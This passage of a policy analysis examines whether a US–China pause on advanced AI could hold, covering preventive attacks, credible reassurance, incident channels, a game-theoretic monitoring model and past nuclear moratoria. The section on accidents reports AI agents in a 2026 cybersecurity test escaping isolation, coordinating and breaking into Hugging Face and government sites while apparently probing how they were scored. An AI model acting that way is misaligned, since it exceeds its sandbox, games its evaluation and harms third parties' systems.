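A hypothetical calculation, which is not from the study, shows how the variables combine. Suppose a government sees a 50 percent chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, and an 80 percent chance that the rival would then abuse it. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, it lowers the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). The government attacks if doing so would cause it 15 percent as much harm as the disaster. If it put the chance of abuse at 40 percent, it would still distrust its rival a good deal, but it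 would wait, because the attack would lower the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the absolute probability of war is low. In the version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM assumes nearly the opposite, that the threat comes from states about to be left behind. One plausible reason for their finding is that a state with AGI would know how valuable AGI was and might have better weapons and defences. If they are right, a pause that starts before anyone has AGI is safer than one that starts afterwards, because no state yet has a monopoly to defend.

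Their conclusion is a judgement based on reasoning about scenarios, and they describe the probability only as "low". A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a nuclear war would want to know whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand.

### What leaders believe about AGI

Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI gives governments a good reason not to panic, but they may not accept it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that a government could attack out of fear of a disarming strike that was technically impossible. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

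A RAND exercise also suggests that people's beliefs about AGI affect how they would respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. They disagreed largely because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise risk nothing, so their choices are weak evidence of what a president would do.

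Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack. It can protect its AI programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by offering reasons to prefer peace, such as transparency or shared technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, whereas protection and reassurance don't depend on identifying an attacker.

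Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals' AI is, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Pausing would lengthen that period, which should trouble supporters of a pause. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. The disagreement matters less for a pause with inspections, which would slow the race and show each side what the other was doing. A pause based on promises alone would prolong the uncertainty Kreps fears.

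Jane Vaynman and Coe traced the rarity of arms control to the risks of monitoring. With Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argues that AI is an especially hard case because civilian and military systems are often identical. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. A government could then check that a rival's data centre was civilian without having to see everything inside it. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to lucrative markets. The distinction would be less reassuring if a civilian system could also design weapons.

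### Making an attack less worthwhile

Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy AGI Rideout and base it on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. They want the country to avoid a disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open. They do not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

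Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium and which includes formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He would therefore add better intelligence, enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and society-wide protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks and pathogens.

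The earlier test for waiting suggests how much these measures could help talks. Under a standstill, a party that saw a 20 percent chance of a first strike needed a 60 percent chance of a deal to keep negotiating. If reassurance cut the perceived risk of a strike to 5 percent, the party would need only about a 28 percent chance of a deal. Resilience helps by making a first strike less damaging. If the perceived risk stayed at 20 percent but a strike would leave the party with a payoff of 0.35 instead of 0.1, it would need a 35 percent chance of a deal.

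Some forms of resilience would make a pause harder to verify. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, but inspectors would then struggle to count chips. Stronger cybersecurity and spare power supplies protect a data centre without hiding it, so they would be better choices for a government that wanted a deal.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it acquired AI that made doing so easy. American developers could keep building under such a promise. But it is an especially hard case of the commitment problem, because it concerns how a future government would use a power that nobody has yet.

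Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may not restrain it later. A $100 billion fine would hurt now but might look trivial if AI had made the country many times richer.

The other is the type shift problem. Governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi in November 2026 that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even if he stayed, Chinese officials might expect his aims to change once dominance was within reach. Past conduct is a poor guide here because no American official has ever held that much power.

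Some Americans may object to reassuring an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that doing so would benefit the United States, since a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the country won. They note that at times in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

### What would make a promise costly to break

A promise is easier to believe if it costs something. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost by asking whether a state that secretly planned to abuse its advantage would also accept them. The table summarises their reasoning, with invented examples in the second and third rows.

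| When the state pays | Example | Would it restrain a state that meant to cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Only if its reputation is worth more than the advantage |
| Now, whatever it does later | Building a joint monitoring centre | No |
| Later, whatever it does | Funding that centre every year | No |
| Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets held in escrow | Only if the deposit is large enough |

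A state does not reassure its rivals by spending money it can never recover. A state that plans to dominate them needs them not to attack before it is ready, so it will pay at least as willingly as an honest one. Once it has the advantage, the earlier spending has no effect on what it does next, because the money is gone whatever it chooses.

Public pledges are somewhat better, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think a country that grew rich and respected through AI would still have something to lose by becoming a tyrant.

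Escrow gives states a material reason to keep the promise, although governments have little experience using it this way. The deposit would have to be enormous, because a state that valued domination at $10 trillion would give up $1 trillion to get it.

A state could instead try to make abuse impossible by building AI that lacks dangerous abilities or refuses to use them against other countries. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how they intend a model to behave. These could include respect for other states' sovereignty, which the United States has pledged in the UN Charter.

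But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and someone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply remove the refusals. A rival would also need to know that no secret second model existed. Even an AI that never helped with weapons might make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest therefore think a strategy of restraint would have to combine many imperfect measures.

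Private assurances prove little by themselves, but regular diplomatic meetings can show whether a government's aims seem to be changing. American officials could also learn whether their own assurances were believable before it was too late to strengthen them.

A pause avoids part of this difficulty because, while it lasts, a rival needs to know only that developers are not building the dangerous system, not what a later government would do with it. Inspectors can check for large training runs more easily than they can check whether a model would help with conquest.

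### Accidents during talks

Even two governments that trusted each other's intentions could not rule out accidents. While taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

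The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

Suppose the target had been a Chinese developer, in the middle of talks on a pause. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers and had no reason to guess that a scoring system was involved. If Beijing had asked for an explanation on 17 July, American officials could in good faith have denied any involvement. Three days later they would have had to say that an American company's software had carried out the attack by itself. A government that saw the company as part of the American state might have taken this as a cover story for sabotage.

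The Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that OpenAI agents had also entered an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. An accident of this kind has therefore already reached a foreign government's systems, though the government was a friendly one.

In another exercise, from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible proved key to shaping the international response. The exercise covered only the American side. A country that wrongly suspected the United States would have to decide how to respond with even less information.

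An incident channel can help by letting a government report an accident before its rival draws its own conclusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of deliberate sabotage in a given month is 1 percent and the chance of an accidental intrusion is 4 percent. A government that suffers an intrusion should then think it 20 percent likely to be deliberate. Suppose also that a government responsible for an accident reports it promptly 80 percent of the time, and that a saboteur falsely reports an accident 20 percent of the time.

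| What the victim hears | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|
| No channel exists | 20 percent |
| The other side promptly reports an accident | 6 percent |
| The channel exists, but the other side is silent | 50 percent |

A channel therefore makes silence more suspicious. This suspicion is useful against a saboteur but dangerous when the responsible government doesn't yet know what happened, as would have been the case for a week in July. Governments would need companies to monitor their agents closely and report intrusions quickly. A message saying that officials were investigating would be better than silence.

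Saboteurs could also use the channel to pass off their attacks as accidents. If they always did, a report would leave the victim 24 percent sure of sabotage, slightly more than if no channel existed. A report would therefore need evidence that is hard to fake, such as detailed logs of the agents' activity. Developers may be reluctant to share those logs with a rival, because the logs could reveal how their models work and where their security is weak.

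### The US–China channel and dialogue

The first US–China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Each side used the meeting to press an existing complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against American restrictions.

The incident channel and regular dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 give officials a more practical task. The next exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

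When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main reported result on AI was the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". It is unclear whether covertly sabotaging a data centre would count as one, and the agreement does not stop a human from ordering such an attack. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's official account also said the two sides would draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but that the White House had not yet published its own account.

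Veja reported on the day of the summit that the two governments had yet to settle the channel's details. To work during a crisis, the channel would need a shared definition of a serious incident, officials on duty at all hours and rules on how soon each side must report one. The vocabulary is also unsettled. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese state media still reported Xi speaking of AI in November.

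EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. A paper on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also supports coordination, arguing that AI safety should be an important topic in any high-level meeting with the United States. An incident channel may suit both leaders because it does not limit what either country builds.

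It has also survived a dispute over chips so far. Three days before the summit, Washington announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and the controls took effect on the day the leaders met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics noted that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. Leaders can discuss accidents without discussing chips, but talks on a pause would have to cover them, because a pause would have to limit how both countries use them.

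Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If either government could suspend the channel during a trade dispute, it might be unavailable when relations were worst and a misunderstanding was most dangerous. RAND has warned that US–China cooperation on AGI will need deliberate diplomacy.

### If a decisive lead is real

Critics can object that reassurance fails when it is needed. If the United States really were about to gain a decisive advantage, China would have to rely on an American promise for its survival. In Root's simplest model, each country does better to sabotage the other whatever the other does, so a friendly statement won't affect either country's choice unless it changes what each stands to gain.

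Patell and Guest largely accept this. They think the measures they describe would probably not completely reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would get such an advantage and want to use it against others. But they reply that real governments are unlikely to be so certain. The earlier calculation, in which an attack has a 50 percent chance of success and is 15 percent as bad as the disaster, shows how much that certainty matters.

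| Chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage | Highest chance of abuse at which the government still waits |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | Any |
| 50 percent | 60 percent |
| 75 percent | 40 percent |
| 100 percent | 30 percent |

If the chance that its rival will gain the advantage is 25 percent, the government waits even if it is sure that the rival would abuse it. At 50 percent, moderately believable assurances might be enough for it to wait. The government needs to be fairly confident of its rival's good intentions only when the advantage looks certain. A government that expected to catch up later would also need the assurances to last only until then.

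Mazarr expects progress to be gradual, which is another reason for optimism. If superintelligence arrives at different times in different fields, and some discoveries take years to put to use, there will be no single moment when a government must strike or lose. But he concedes that this could change if one profound threshold emerged, and fully automated AI research might be one.

Reassurance will probably work best early, while a decisive lead still looks doubtful, and less well as one side approaches it. A pause could keep the chance of such a lead from rising while governments worked on stronger guarantees. Patell and Guest treat restraint and a decision not to build superintelligence as separate options, but a government could pursue both.

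## Whether time in a pause favours the side that cheats

Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about whether a country that complies becomes safer or more exposed the longer the pause lasts.

A country with a lead in AI needs enough time to discover a breakout and respond before it loses that lead. Inspectors may improve, which would make a pause safer over time. But factories would keep making chips, so a government that waited two years before cheating would have much more computing power to cheat with. In the November working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan models how this growth in computing power could undo a pause.

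### Why a frozen lead can still shrink

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader's work, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it helps most when the follower is far behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

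For a follower whose own research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time in months is

ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the progress from diffusion divided by the progress from own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in the six months that separate them. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress and catching up takes twice as long.

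If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but each country's compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls more slowly, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 at month 12 and 5.74 at month 24.

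Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change during those two years. In Powell's account of preventive war, a state can at least watch its rival grow stronger, but here the rival's ability to break out grows while its models stay the same.

### Four outcomes and the cost of monitoring

Gan combines the catch-up time with a game in which each government decides at a public review date whether to keep pausing or advance in secret. The values below are the same for both countries.

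| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond in time | 1.0 |

Gan gets these numbers by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A country loses 0.8 by advancing and 0.2 by pausing. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, to the country that breaks out.

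Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each get a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the complying country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

Gan measures monitoring by how often it would expose a breakout. At a rate of 0.05 findings a month, inspectors would have about a 5 percent chance of exposing a breakout in any given month. The rate must be high enough to deter cheating, but both countries must also be willing to pay for it. An agreement can meet both conditions only if

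ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η

where w is the response window in months, C is the value of a joint pause, R is the value of a race and η is the cost of monitoring. The term ξ stands for the temptation to break out. It is the natural logarithm of (T − R) / (C − R), where T is the value of a successful breakout. In words, temptation divided by the response window must not exceed the gain from cooperation divided by the cost of monitoring.

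With Gan's numbers, the temptation is 0.383, the gain from cooperation is 1.5 and the cost of monitoring is 27. The right-hand side, the highest rate of findings that either country will pay for, is therefore about 0.056 a month. The left-hand side rises as the window shrinks, and the two sides are equal when the window is 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
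|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gained from the pause, so both would rather race. Before then, cooperation is possible but not certain. A race is also a stable outcome of the game, because neither country wants to be the only one to pause.

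### What moves the date

Governments could make the agreement last longer by reducing the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, where the pause lasts 36 months, halving that cost would make cooperation possible through month 31.8. The game stops applying at that point because the pause would end before a new breakout could succeed, not because the agreement has failed.

The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third. If the game's assumed 10 percent risk falls by the same proportion, the joint pause becomes more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

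| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the game stops applying |
| Equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
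| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Each month that a developer needs to resume work shortens the agreement by about four months. A government could therefore gain a lot by keeping its researchers and data centres ready to restart, but a rival might mistake these preparations for a planned breakout.

An agreement is hardest to sustain between near-equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if it cheated, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at first. If the two countries were equally capable, a cheater would be ahead from the first day, and the agreement could work only if a small lead weren't decisive. If a decisive lead had to be worth 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation could last through month 12.4.

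China is probably closer to the United States than the follower in Gan's paper is to the leader. The follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed, at the same date and level of capability. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On that estimate, China's research would run at about 25 percent of the American speed if both countries used their chips equally well. That is close to a case in Gan's paper where the follower catches up in 9.1 months and cooperation lasts only through month 8.

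### Deterrence with a one-in-three chance of detection

At the start of the pause, monitoring deters a breakout even though it has only about a 32 percent chance of exposing one in time. A cheater has a 32 percent chance of a payoff of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2, for an average of 2.5. Complying is also worth 2.5, so cheating brings no gain.

This may satisfy an economist, but probably not a defence minister. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control over AI more than its rival had assumed, would have about a 68 percent chance of success. Even if the countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, at the start they would have only a 49 percent chance of exposing a breakout in time. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would cost each country more than three times what it gained from the pause.

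A government that thought a successful breakout would leave it permanently powerless might want more protection than this, and might turn to sabotage to get it. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breakout can only restart or wait, so the game can't show whether a shrinking window makes an attack more likely. But if the window became too short for a restart to work, a country that wanted to stop a breakout would have fewer peaceful options.

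Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and a government with less than six months to respond would have less time to check them.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan, the paper's sole author, calls the calibration illustrative. The six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time and the speed of AI progress come from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a possible future, so the model is not an independent check on Plan A. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The general result that more compute shortens the window is better supported than the specific estimate of month 18.9.

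Whether monitoring can deter cheating depends heavily on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. The game uses milder risks than Gan's simulation, which assigns an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than restart, because a race would probably destroy both countries. The follower can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the leader's threat to restart to work, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

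If AI is much less dangerous, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but a pause is worth less, so the countries won't pay much to monitor it. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins. Taken literally, the model implies that a pause works best when governments fear a race enough to pay for inspections but not so much that they would let a cheater win.

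Gan also concedes that the follower's breakout might not be decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but then it has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow. The leader restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore a serious threat only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a government could use better models for cyberattacks before its rival recovered. If all that matters is who builds that AI first, the leader has much less reason to fear a breakout, or to attack to stop one.

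The model assumes the follower secretly runs its whole normal research programme, whereas in Plan A's worst case a government hides only about 1.5 percent of existing chips. On Gan's assumption about compute and research speed, a follower with 1.5 percent of its chips would do its own research about 12 percent as fast as before. The steady-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. This estimate may still be too short, because the formula assumes a small secret team could learn from the leader as quickly as a whole industry could.

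### Whether compute has to keep growing

If compute stopped growing when a pause began, a breakout in month 24 would take as long as one in month 1, and time would no longer favour the cheater. Plan A would let compute grow, and its main pause would last about five years. At Gan's growth rate, each country's compute would increase about a thousandfold in that time. Extending the equations that far gives a catch-up time of about one month. The chip industry is unlikely to sustain such growth for five years, but even much slower growth could shorten the catch-up time considerably.

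*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it. A cap would be very disruptive because the same chips serve ordinary customers. Governments may be more willing to stop training new models than to stop expanding the services that run on existing ones.

Scher and colleagues think monitoring existing chip production is quite feasible, because very few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. China's own supply chain is a growing exception. Scher and colleagues would restrict the sale of chip-making equipment more tightly than the sale of chips, because AI chips last only a few years,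 while a country that imported the equipment could keep adding to its supply.

Tracking new chips would help even without a cap. If inspectors knew where every new chip went, a cheater would have to rely on chips it had hidden before the pause, which would wear out and fall behind newer ones. Time might then favour the side that complied.

### Rushing before the freeze

Governments would need months to negotiate a pause, which would give developers time to rush ahead of it.

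Fishing provides one of the most carefully measured cases. On 1 January 2015 the Pacific nation of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, an area of ocean about the size of California, to commercial fishing. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite data on fishing boats to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other islands. The trends were nearly identical until September 2013, when Google searches first showed public awareness of a possible closure. Fishing in the protected area then rose by 130 percent because of the expected ban. The extra fishing before the closure equalled 1.5 years of the fishing that the ban later prevented.

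Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Unraveling the blue paradox* that a strong El Niño caused a surge in fishing across several countries' waters and the high seas. They were replying to the online version of McDermott and colleagues' paper, published the year before the printed one. McDermott and colleagues had tried to rule out such causes by comparing two parts of Kiribati's waters and adjusting for differences in sea temperature. Neither step is conclusive, because El Niño can move tuna from one part of the ocean to another, so the size of the rush remains in dispute.

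*Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* examines a later closure, of the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts monument in the Atlantic. Tuna boats arrived there in late 2016, after the closure was announced, though none had fished there at that time of year in the previous two years. But there was just as much fishing nearby, outside the monument, so the boats had probably come for the good fishing that autumn rather than to beat the closure. The fishers also had only two months' notice, compared with 16 months in the Phoenix Islands.

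Chips are a closer comparison. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia's A100 chips while it was still legal to sell them in China, and that buyers still stockpile whenever they expect new American restrictions.

The best-documented rush came before the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. According to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, the three companies had started preparing for restrictions the year before. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth more than $12 billion, and several billion dollars' worth of chips arrived before the restrictions. An executive at a supplier said the Chinese customers were "very calm" afterwards because they had known the restrictions were coming.

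These figures come from unnamed sources, and some of the demand had nothing to do with restrictions. Tencent, for example, had begun adding DeepSeek's model to its messaging app in February and needed more computing power to run it. The companies got much less than they asked for, because the restrictions came before Nvidia could fill the orders.

Buyers of chip-making equipment behaved similarly, rushing to buy ahead of American, Japanese and Dutch controls, according to Semafor's *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*. Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders* reports that China imported $4.3 billion of this equipment in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. Deng's *China's chip imports surge as firms stockpile ahead of fresh US restrictions* reports that chip imports also grew in 2024 while buyers expected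 limits on high-bandwidth memory. This is weaker evidence of a rush, because the seven-month total of $212 billion covers chips of every kind.

A rush to buy chips before a freeze could do more lasting harm than a rush to fish before a ban. Fish stocks can start to recover once the ban begins, but a developer can use its stockpiled chips to cheat for several years. In Gan's model, a follower that doubled its compute just before the freeze would be as dangerous on the first day as it would otherwise have been in month 6, so cooperation would last through month 12.9 instead of 18.9.

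Export controls are an imperfect guide to a negotiated pause because the United States imposed them on buyers who had no say in the terms and little reason to help. Parties to a pause could agree to freeze first and negotiate the details later, as Plan A proposes, or base each country's limits on the chips it owned before the talks became public. A rush to buy chips would then bring little advantage, provided inspectors could establish what each country had owned.

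### How a pause ends

In Gan's example, a fixed end date protects the leader from a late breakout, because the leader is due to restart before a follower that breaks out after month 31.8 could catch up. But a fixed date also lets every developer plan to be ready when the pause ends.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such an agreement should end. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, has many precedents and gives governments time to work out better conditions for lifting the limits. But developers who were confident the agreement would lapse could use the final months to prepare for faster development. Finke says governments might have to extend the limits to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies and other interested groups would also know when to lobby against renewal.

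Much of this preparation would not violate the agreement. A developer could build data centres, collect training data and plan its next model while obeying a cap on training. A rival would find it hard to tell whether the developer planned to start training after the agreement expired or while it was still in force. The Soviet Union's resumption of nuclear tests in 1961 gives governments a reason to worry about the second possibility.

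Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years and creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover preparation for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is mainly worried that a country outside the agreement, having been far behind, will acquire enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and start to build a data centre. The members would need to be free to act before it catches up. The fastest developer so far took about four months to build a frontier data centre, while the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Finke bases the notice period on the four-month figure,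 and says that faster construction could make even four months' notice too long.

Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which about 70 percent had longer notice periods. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, required six months, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12. That treaty also keeps a withdrawing country bound while it is involved in an armed conflict. A similar rule for AI would stop a government from using a crisis as an excuse to leave, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might ignore it.

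Notice gives the remaining parties some of the time that monitoring is supposed to provide. In the first 31 months of Gan's example, a leader that restarted four months after the follower gave notice would still be ahead, even if the follower started cheating on the day it gave notice. In the last year of a five-year agreement, the leader might not still be ahead if compute had kept growing at close to Gan's rate. A notice period that suits the first year may therefore be too long for the last. Parties could shorten it over time, or let the others restart as soon as one gave notice.

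Withdrawal can also cause a dispute about whether the pause still applies. Many countries do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a government announced that it was leaving an AI agreement and its rival rejected the reason, they would disagree about whether the next training run was legal or a breakout. Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

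### What to measure

Researchers could test some of Gan's assumptions before any pause begins. The most useful test would measure how much of China's progress depends on American work. Gan calculates this share as 81 percent from an assumed gap and catch-up time, not from observation. If the true share were 41 percent, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months and cooperation would last only through month 2.5. Researchers could check whether Chinese developers slow down when American companies release fewer models, although they would have to allow for changes in chip supply over the same period.

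They would also need better figures on compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its public database covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing performance. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, and American export controls may have given owners more reason to be secretive. Sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips and memory could fill part of the gap, but inspectors would still have to find the chips that smugglers had resold.

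Governments could measure how well they detect cheating by staging mock breakouts. One team would hide a training run among ordinary data-centre work, and another would look for it with the tools a treaty would allow. If inspectors found half of these runs within a year, the detection rate would be about 0.058 a month, enough to deter a breakout in Gan's example until around month 20. Governments would also learn what the monitoring cost and how often it produced false alarms. Developers that have paused on their own could record how long they took to return to full speed.

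The value a government places on controlling AI is much harder to measure, because the government has a reason to understate it during negotiations. A rival could learn something from how much inspection the government accepts, although refusing inspection would not prove that the government meant to cheat.

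## Past standstills and what happened while they lasted

Gan's model shows how a standstill could fail in theory, but governments have also tried them in practice. Since 1958 they have agreed, or nearly agreed, to pause nuclear tests and activity involving missile sites, plutonium, nerve gas and enriched uranium while diplomats negotiated something more lasting. In every case at least one government had a reason to act before the talks ended.

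### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and people around the world feared the fallout. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American records, Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 such tests between 1953 and 1958.

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, which put pressure on Washington to do the same. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. In *Statement by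 the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (Eisenhower, 1958), he called supervision of a ban "technically possible".

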